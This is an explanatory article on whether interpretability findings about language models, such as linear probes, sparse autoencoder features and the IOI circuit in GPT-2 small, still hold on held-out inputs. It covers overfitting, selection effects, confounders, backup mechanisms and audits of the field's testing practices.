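# Whether interpretability findings hold on held-out inputs

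## What is a held-out input for an interpretability finding?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the network's parameters, until the network does well at its task. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, so even the developers do not know how the finished network gets from an input to an answer. Interpretability researchers may report that a network represents a certain property of a sentence, or that a handful of its components account for most of its performance on a certain task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

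Any interpretability finding comes from running the network on particular inputs. A held-out input is one that the researchers used neither to derive the finding nor to choose it over the alternatives. Applying this definition takes some care because researchers use inputs in different ways for different kinds of finding.

### One network and one task

Much of this research uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the word "Mary". The opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of them as its subject, and the correct next word is the other name, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling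 in names, places and objects at random. Templated sentences are stilted, but a researcher can change one name in them and keep everything else the same.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters in 12 layers. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds 768 numbers, called activations, for every token. The network computes activations afresh for each input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so it produces 14 × 768 = 10,752 activations at each layer, counting only the main channel that runs from one layer to the next.

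At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". This is more sensitive than the share of correct answers because it also shows the effect of a component that shifts the scores without changing which name scores higher.

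### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. "The indirect object is Mary" and "the repeated name came second" could both be features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe features as directions. We can treat the 768 activations at a token as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. An active feature moves the point along its own direction, and the more strongly it is active, the further the point moves. When several features are active, their movements add up. Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron (a single unit).

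A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. Researchers therefore can't rely on reading single neurons and need a method to find the directions.

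One method is to choose a property and train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict it from activations. To build a probe for name order, a researcher could label a thousand IOI sentences by whether the indirect object comes first, record the 768 activations at the last token of each, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects correlation. It can show that the activations carry the information without showing that the network uses it.

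A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the usual form. Write a for the activations. The SAE first computes how active each feature is,

h = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc),

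where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

â = W_dec h + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimize the squared error between a and â plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries of h. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and so a candidate feature. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features, 32 times the number of activations it takes as input.

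### Circuits and the faithfulness score

Probes and SAEs describe what the activations contain, while a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The components are often attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They interpret these heads as working together to discard the repeated name and output the remaining one.

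To test a circuit, researchers ablate (switch off) everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. The simplest method is to set a component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output having its ordinary average. Wang and colleagues therefore substituted an average, taken over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names instead of the usual two. This average keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. A third method is resample ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on another input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this method. Its advantage is that every substituted value is one the component actually produces on some input.

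Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with the rest ablated, reproduces the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, both use this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the score gap between the right and the wrong answer, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. In a made-up example, suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4.0 above "John" on average, and ablating every component shrinks the gap to 0.5. A circuit with a gap of 3.3 then has a faithfulness of (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, which means it recovers 80% of the difference between the empty network's gap and the full model's.

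The score can fall below 0 or above 1. If some components outside the circuit push the full model towards "John", ablating them can widen the gap to, say, 4.7, which gives f = 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. A circuit with a gap of −0.2 ranks the wrong name above the right one and does worse than the empty network, with f = −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for held-out inputs. First, it compares averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out. If the full model's gap is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's gaps are 6 and 2, f is exactly 1 even though the circuit is wrong about both. Second, when the full model barely beats the empty one, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small differences can change the score a lot. Rai and colleagues test each model only on tasks it performs with reasonable accuracy, which helps avoid this problem. The restriction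 also makes sense because if a model cannot do a task, there is no ability for a circuit to explain.

Wang and colleagues originally used a different criterion, the difference between m(full model) and m(C), with no empty baseline. "Faithfulness" figures from different papers are therefore not always on the same scale.

### Three sets of inputs that all pass for "training data"

A statement that researchers tested a finding "outside the training data" can mean at least three things.

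The model's training data are the examples it trained on. For GPT-2 small, that is WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI did not release, so researchers generally use an open imitation called OpenWebText. The discovery data are the inputs from which the researchers derived the finding. The selection data are the inputs they used to choose among candidate findings.

| | Probe for name order | SAE | IOI circuit |
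|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training data | WebText | WebText | WebText |
| Discovery data | Labelled sentences that set the probe's weights | Texts whose activations set the SAE's weights | Prompts on which researchers score each component's importance |
| Selection data | Sentences for choosing the layer, the token position or the threshold | Texts for choosing the number of features or the penalty λ | Prompts for choosing how many components to keep |

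The top row is the same throughout, and for most findings it does not decide whether an input is held out. For example, a sentence from WebText, which GPT-2 small was trained on, can still be held out for a probe, but a sentence used to fit the probe's weights is not held out, even if GPT-2 small never saw it. The model's training data matter when researchers take their measurements on the same examples that trained the network.

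Selection data are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a researcher fits a probe at each of the 12 layers, compares all 12 on a fresh batch of sentences and reports the best. None of the probes was fitted on that batch, but the researcher used it to choose the best one, so the reported score will tend to be too high. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a subtler case. They tried to predict from SAE features whether GPT-2 small would fail on an IOI prompt. They ranked the features by how differently they respond to failures and successes across all 300 prompts, and kept the top ones. They then scored a classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the prompts, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been tested. The classifier was never fitted on the fifth it was tested on, but the ranking had used those prompts, so in the strict sense they were selection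 data. Their comparison classifier doesn't have this problem because it reads all 768 raw activations, with no ranking.

Whether an input is held out for an SAE depends on the SAE's discovery data, which is the text it was trained on. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on IOI prompts and others on OpenWebText. A prompt from the IOI training set is discovery data for the first group and, barring a coincidence, held out for the second. A person or a language model then looks at texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label, perhaps "the name Mary". The label is a separate finding, and those texts are its discovery data. On new text, a feature can still help reconstruct activations even if its label no longer fits.

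Rai and colleagues describe a common workflow for finding circuits, in which researchers rank the connections by importance and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on the held-out test set. But a test set used to choose the circuit's size is selection data, so its prompts are no longer held out, and a score of 80% on them is partly a result of the stopping rule. Mueller and colleagues avoid this with more splits. Their benchmark has a training split for discovering circuits, a validation split for tuning, a public test set for quick comparisons, and a private test set that researchers can submit to but cannot see. The private set protects against a team checking the public test set after every change and keeping whatever helps, which gradually turns the public set into selection data too.

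A circuit also depends on the inputs that supply the values for ablation. Mueller and colleagues point out that these inputs partly define the task. If the values come from an altered sentence in which a random name replaces the original one, the circuit has to account for the model's preference for "Mary" over a random name rather than over "John". A thorough held-out test of a circuit therefore needs fresh altered sentences as well as fresh prompts.

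### Four tests of increasing difficulty

Held-out inputs can differ from the discovery data by a little or a lot. The mildest test uses fresh inputs drawn in the same way, such as new sentences from the same generator. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's generator has 29 names, 8 objects, 8 places and 4 templates, which allows 29 × 28 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 207,872 different sentences. A second sample of 300 would contain almost no repeated sentences and almost no new words. Passing this test rules out that the finding fits only the quirks of one sample, but the finding may still depend on those four templates or eight objects.

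The next kind of held-out input is a task variant, which is the same task with changed wording, length, difficulty or subject matter. Makelov and colleagues use modest variants. They split their names, objects and places equally between training and test, and use one of their three templates only in the test. The private IOI set of Mueller and colleagues also contains names and objects that are absent from the public sets. Rai and colleagues make larger changes to IOI and other tasks, varying complexity (three people in the sentence instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) and domain (single letters instead of names). In all of these variants, the rule connecting input to answer stays the same, and a person who understood the task would hardly notice the change.

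Under distribution shift, the test inputs differ in kind from the discovery data. An SAE trained on IOI prompts might have to reconstruct activations from ordinary web pages, or a probe fitted to template sentences might have to detect name order in a novel. The line between a variant and a shift is a matter of judgement, and researchers should state what they changed whichever term they use. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing under distribution shift for probes in particular. A probe has so many activations to draw on that it can easily rely on something that accompanies the property only in the discovery data.

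The last test concerns worst-case inputs. A circuit can match the full model well on average but differ greatly on a small share of inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso look for the inputs on which the two disagree most. For a large sample of prompts, each with an altered sentence for the ablation, they compute the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. They report the maximum and the high percentiles. They also work out how large the sample has to be. With 1,282 independent draws, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with a probability of at least 95%. No sample of this kind can bound the true maximum, because it may not include the worst input.

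Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, check circuits by proof instead of by sampling inputs. They define a small region around each input in a set and require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's at every point in every region. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and run a verification program that tries to prove the bound. The method suits images because pixel values vary continuously. It is less obvious what a region around an IOI sentence would be, since words are discrete.

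The order of difficulty is only rough, because where the inputs come from and how strictly they are scored are separate choices. The first kind of worst-case test described above stays within the original task, and the second stays near listed inputs. A circuit could pass either one and still fail on ordinary sentences of another type.

### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is a finding's score on its discovery data minus its score on held-out inputs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on its training sentences and 0.80 on new ones has a transfer gap of 0.15. The gap is hard to interpret without both scores, because a probe that scores 0.55 on both sets of sentences has no gap but is nearly useless.

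A large transfer gap may mean that the finding is specific to the data it was discovered on, or that the new inputs are harder for any finding of that kind. To separate the two, Rai and colleagues discover a second circuit on the variant and compare both circuits on the variant's test prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a circuit discovered on two-person sentences scores 0.80 on those sentences and 0.50 on three-person sentences, a transfer gap of 0.30. If a circuit discovered on three-person sentences scores only 0.55 on them, the first circuit falls just 0.05 short, and most of the gap comes from the variant. If the second circuit scores 0.85, the shortfall is 0.35 and the first circuit has failed to transfer. Sampling noise can produce small differences in either direction, so Rai and colleagues count a failure only when the shortfall exceeds an estimate of that noise.

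### New inputs and new models

Researchers also say that a finding "generalises" when it appears in another network, which is a separate question from whether it holds on held-out inputs. Trott (2025) examines generalisation across networks at length in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a claim about one instance justifies saying about another. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the "same" component in two networks. A head's position within its layer is usually arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fourth head of a layer to do the same job in both.

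Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. They may perform the same function, emerge at a similar point in training, appear at a similar depth, interact with similar components, or occupy similar regions of weight space. He regards the first as the minimum and the others as informative extras. In a footnote, he adds that particular prompts could be another axis of variation, which connects his question to held-out inputs.

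Testing a finding on new inputs is simpler than testing it on a new model. The parameters have not changed, so each head is the same head, and researchers only have to check whether it still does what they said it does. Success on one test does not settle the other. A circuit might explain IOI in GPT-2 small however anyone words the sentence, yet have no counterpart in any other network. Or researchers might find matching circuits in ten networks, using the same 15 templates each time, and still not know what happens on a sixteenth template.

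## Why can a finding fit its own data and fail on new inputs?

There are four main causes. The method may be flexible enough to fit anything. The researchers may have picked the finding because it happened to score well. Another property may coincide with the intended one throughout the discovery data. Or the network may handle other inputs with parts that the discovery data never activate. These causes often occur together, but they require different tests.

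### Too much freedom

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary and labels each point by the side it falls on. On a line, a single threshold can separate one red point from one blue point. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points however we colour them, unless all three lie on one line. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labelling of up to d + 1 points if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

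We can see why by counting equations. Give each statement a target y of +1 or −1, and require the probe's output to match it:

w · x + b = y

The unknowns are the d weights in w and the offset b, and each statement adds one equation. If there are at most d + 1 points, in general position, the equations have an exact solution whatever the targets are. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 unknowns, so it can fit 1,000 statements perfectly even if a coin toss decided every label. On new statements with coin-toss labels, it will be right half the time. With random labels, the chance of a perfect fit is still one half at 2(d + 1) = 8,194 statements.

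Held-out scores match this prediction. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports on probes trained on 1,000 examples with random labels. Under five-fold cross-validation, their average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 in each of three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. Probes on the same activations told real images from noise with at least 0.99 accuracy.

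The usual remedy is regularisation, which restricts the probe's freedom during fitting. Without it, a standard logistic probe has no best set of weights once the classes are separable. For an example on the correct side of the boundary with an output of 2, the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127. Doubling all the weights doubles the output to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Training then favours larger weights that fit a quirk of the sample only if they reduce the loss by more than they increase the penalty.

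*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the strength of the penalty, λ, matters for probes on six language models and six datasets. When the researchers chose λ separately for each layer on a validation set, accuracy on a separate test set, averaged over layers, was 3.52 percentage points higher than with a small fixed penalty. The tuned probes were also more stable when the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted the probes. The median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, against 0.81 for the fixed penalty.

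A probe can work well even with far more activations than examples. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that the number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle, because structure in the data can make inference possible. Random labels have no such structure, so no regularization penalty will help a probe predict them on new statements. The network under study can also have too much capacity, and may store individual training examples as features.

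### Control tasks

Testing on a fresh sample may not reveal memorisation if the sample repeats items from the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe predicts a word's tag (noun, verb or one of 43 others) from its activations. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and recalling its tag.

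Hewitt and Liang measured how easily a probe can memorise with a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

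They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang scored the probes on sentences outside the training set, but the scores on random tags are still high because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences. A test restricted to new words would bring those scores down to chance.

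Dropout, the most popular regularisation method at the time, switches off random inputs and units during training. It did not consistently make the nonlinear probes more selective. A penalty on the weights could help, but only at the right strength.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

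*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task's random tags can only come from the probe. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they contribute to that success too. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to test a probe on new words, but does not prove that it has memorised the real task.

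### Selection

A finding can also be poorly supported because researchers searched through many candidates. Suppose a researcher is looking for a neuron that detects lies. She has 100 statements, half of them lies, and a network with 10,000 neurons. For each statement, every neuron is on or off with equal probability, whether or not the statement is a lie. If she reads "on" as "lie", each neuron classifies 50 statements correctly on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5.

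A score of 69 is 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and a given neuron has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of scoring at least that high. Among 10,000 neurons, 0.9 are expected to do so, so the best neuron will typically score about 69. On 100 new statements, that neuron will get about 50 right, because its high score was due to chance.

More data helps. With 1,000 statements, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 percentage points, and the best of 10,000 useless neurons scores only about 56%. Trying fewer candidates also helps, but with 100 statements, the best of 12 independent guessers still scores about 58% on average.

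A similar effect appears in real probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the correctness labels used to train probes on medical questions. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, roughly chance. Taking only the best layer for each combination of model and writing style raised the average to about 0.56, and the highest value was 0.622. An AUROC of 0.56 is still weak, but the increase comes entirely from choosing layers after seeing their scores.

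SAEs make the search much larger. Among 32,768 features with no relation to a label, about 1,600 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a statistical method called knockoffs to account for these chance results. He took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for those related to the sentiment of film reviews. For each feature, he generated a synthetic copy that preserves the correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to sentiment. He then fitted one classifier to the features and their copies.

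An uninformative feature should score higher than its copy about as often as it scores lower. The number of features that score lower by a certain margin therefore estimates how many score higher by that margin through luck. Enkhbayar set the margin so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries, and 129 of the 512 features passed.

His conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, because a feature may carry a weak signal and still miss the cut. The guarantee also relies on treating the features' activity as roughly Gaussian, a questionable approximation when most features are zero most of the time. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data, so it does not show how well the selected features would work on new reviews.

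The ranking step in circuit discovery is also a form of selection. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this step can turn small fluctuations in the importance scores into large differences between circuits. Only components that score above a cut-off are included, so slightly different prompts can swap a component just above it with one just below.

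### Circular analysis and the dead salmon

Neuroscientists faced the same error in brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels and estimates the activity in each. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to an experiment and analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data both to select voxels and to measure the effect in them.

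Researchers showed that selecting voxels with the test data included can make a classifier look accurate even when there is no signal to find. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. First they used all the scans to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions. Then they split the scans, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated the procedure, the results were just as good.

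The classifier never trained on the test half, but the voxels had been chosen using it. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still well above chance, while accuracy for the task fell to chance. Nothing in the original analysis showed that only the object-type result was partly real. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked SAE features over all 300 prompts, which could introduce the same kind of error, though the distortion would not necessarily be as large.

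The practice was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. The distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that all 57 were wrong. They recommend selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another. With cross-validation, researchers have to repeat the selection inside every fold.

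In a more famous warning from the same year, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found voxels that seemed to respond, because they had tested a great many without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a language model from 2018, after setting all its parameters to random values. On 300 film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations.

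But a probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, and this result is harder to dismiss. The paper then compares probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 reviews. To get the p-value, it counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by 101. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their scores statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. In a similar test on part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

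A probe can predict sentiment from a random network's activations because the network still turns different words into different activations. If "awful" appears mostly in negative reviews, the probe can learn to respond to it and will keep working on new reviews. The random network's activations therefore do carry information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to training. Testing on held-out inputs can't reveal this mistake, so researchers also need to compare the trained network with a random one.

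### Confounding

A confounder is another property that accompanies the intended one throughout the discovery data. Suppose a network represents whether a statement is true along one direction, with a value of +1 or −1, and whether it is phrased confidently along another, with a value of +3 or −3. In the discovery data, every true statement is confident and every false one is hesitant. A probe that uses only the truth direction and a probe that uses only the confidence direction both classify these statements perfectly, and adding more statements of the same kind cannot distinguish the two probes.

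Regularisation does not solve this problem, and in this example it makes it worse. The smallest weights that give an output of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones are 0.1 on truth and 0.3 on confidence, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. For a true statement in hesitant wording, the output is 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe will score 100% on any fresh sample from the original source and 0% on statements where truth and confidence disagree. Real truth probes face a version of this problem when the true answer is also the prescribed answer in every training example.

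Shuffling the labels does not detect a confounder, because it breaks the labels' link to the confounder as well as to the property the probe is meant to read. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* concluded that its probe reads correctness and not spurious structure after AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to near chance with shuffled labels. This test rules out a probe that scores well regardless of the labels, but not one that reads some other property of the correct answers.

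When researchers suspect a particular confounder, they can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the relation between position and success but removes any other relation between the activations and success. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position alone does not explain their scores, although some other confounder still might.

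A finding about text may fail on new inputs because it depends on the wording of the original ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the input text, not the model's activations. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may only be picking up surface wording.

The data used to evaluate a finding can also contain confounders. In one common test of an SAE feature's label, a scorer sees snippets of text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks match the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scorer on such snippets without the labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels. The scorer could infer much of the answer from how researchers had constructed the snippets, so a high score on them is weak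 evidence that the label is right.

A probe's errors can reveal a confounder. Hewitt and Liang's large nonlinear probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect it combined two separate signals, one for proper names and one for plural-looking endings. This shortcut works for most names, so it causes errors only on names that break the pattern.

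### Several mechanisms

The previous finding was wrong about its discovery data, though nobody could tell. A finding can also be right about those data but incomplete. Imagine a network that does the IOI task with component A when the sentence has two people and with component B when it has three. B is inactive on two-person sentences, so ablating it to zero changes nothing, and a circuit with only A has a faithfulness of 1 on those sentences.

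On three-person sentences, A is inactive and the circuit does nothing, so its faithfulness is 0. If a tenth of the sentences have three people and both kinds of sentence have the same score gap, the overall faithfulness is 0.9, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a good circuit with a little noise. Real networks may also use several mechanisms for what looks like a single task. An SAE can have the same problem, because its training doesn't reward learning a feature that never occurs in the training text.

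Backup mechanisms are harder still, because both parts are active all the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating either component to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still copies X. So A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, since they are equally small.

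Testing more inputs can't distinguish the three circuits either, because there are only two possible inputs and all three circuits give the correct output for both. We can distinguish them by intervening on one component. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the full network under every such intervention.

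In a larger network, A and B might match on all the discovery data but differ on other inputs. If B stops copying X on some new kind of input, a circuit with only B will fail there, while one with only A will keep working. The researchers could not have used the original faithfulness scores to choose between the two circuits.

### Which inputs expose which cause

| Cause | Fresh sample from the same source | Varied or shifted inputs | Other useful checks |
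|---|---|---|---|
| Too much freedom | Exposes it, unless the probe has memorised items that recur | Expose it if the items are new | Random labels, control tasks |
| Selection | Exposes it, if the sample played no part in the choice | Expose it | Correction for the number of candidates |
| Confounding | Does not expose it | Expose it if the two properties come apart | Controls for a suspected confounder |
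| Several mechanisms | Does not expose it | Expose it if they activate the other parts | Interventions on single components |

Fresh samples from the same source, however large, can't expose a confounder that is present throughout it. When the model uses several mechanisms, a fresh sample can sometimes expose one that the finding missed, because the source may contain a few inputs on which the model uses it. But if only one input in 1,000 is of this kind, a fresh sample of 300 has a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance of containing none.

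Testing on varied inputs doesn't guarantee that a researcher will catch the problem either. In the truth and confidence example, she could switch from geography to chemistry and see no drop in performance, because the true statements about chemistry might also be the confident ones. She has to vary the property that causes the problem, so she needs some idea of what it could be.

Shifted inputs can expose all four causes, but a low score on them alone would not show which cause is responsible, so it is better to test on a fresh sample too. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on its discovery data, 0.85 on a fresh sample and 0.60 on reworded statements. The first drop, of 0.10, suggests excess freedom or selection, and more discovery data or a stronger penalty may reduce it. The second drop, of 0.25, suggests a confounder or another mechanism, unless the reworded statements are simply harder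 for any probe. More data from the original source would do little about the second drop, so the researcher would need to add reworded statements to the discovery data.

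## How often are findings tested on held-out inputs?

Nobody knows how often findings are tested on held-out inputs, because no published survey appears to classify interpretability papers by the inputs researchers used to evaluate their findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that existing work often reports results on selected examples or narrow sets of inputs, but this is a general judgement, not a count. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. They list explanations that fail on broader data and results from hand-picked examples among potential pitfalls, but don't count how often either occurs.

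A census of how often interpretability papers test their findings on held-out inputs would be feasible. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) recorded how researchers in that field validate their results out of sample. Two auditors read every paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more papers, using language models to code 56,800 from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. One of its seven yes-or-no items is whether a paper specifies its dataset splits. The trend line for that item rose by 2.19 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by 0.41 points a year from 2019.

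These figures cover AI research in general. Even for interpretability papers alone, the item would not show how often findings are tested on held-out inputs, because researchers can specify the split they used to train a network and still fit and score a probe on the same sentences.

### Two audits of interpretability research

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a network should state the assumptions behind them. To support this, one person coded ten papers. They include the IOI paper of Wang and colleagues, the 2023 paper that introduced ACDC (an algorithm that automates the search for circuits) and several SAE papers. The coder recorded four things about each:

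- what kind of causal claim the abstract makes
- whether the main text states the assumptions behind it
- whether the authors ran a test that could have falsified the claim
- whether they offered a score such as faithfulness in place of stated assumptions

None of the ten papers has a section on assumptions, though six discuss them in part. None has a full falsification test by the coder's standard, but three have a partial one. Five use a score in place of assumptions, and three more do so with caveats.

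Held-out testing is not among the four items. The item on falsification is the closest, but the coding rules do not cover which inputs a test used. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and they say their counts do not estimate prevalence.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people coding each one from its title, abstract and publication details. Again they found no paper with a section on assumptions. They treat this as their most robust result, but the evidence for it is limited because an abstract rarely reveals which sections a paper has. The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer about whether a paper discloses its assumptions for 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that use a score in place of assumptions was 19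 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. A census of held-out testing would have to use full texts, since abstracts seldom describe data splits.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments to check whether findings generalise. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, code and data, runs the code, and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist. They applied it to 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

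Three checklist items concern generalisation. The agent checks whether the finding holds in a new model, whether it holds on a new data instance, and whether any new method works on a similar task. One successful example is enough to pass each item, and the agent has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times on every output and recorded a pass only if all three runs passed.

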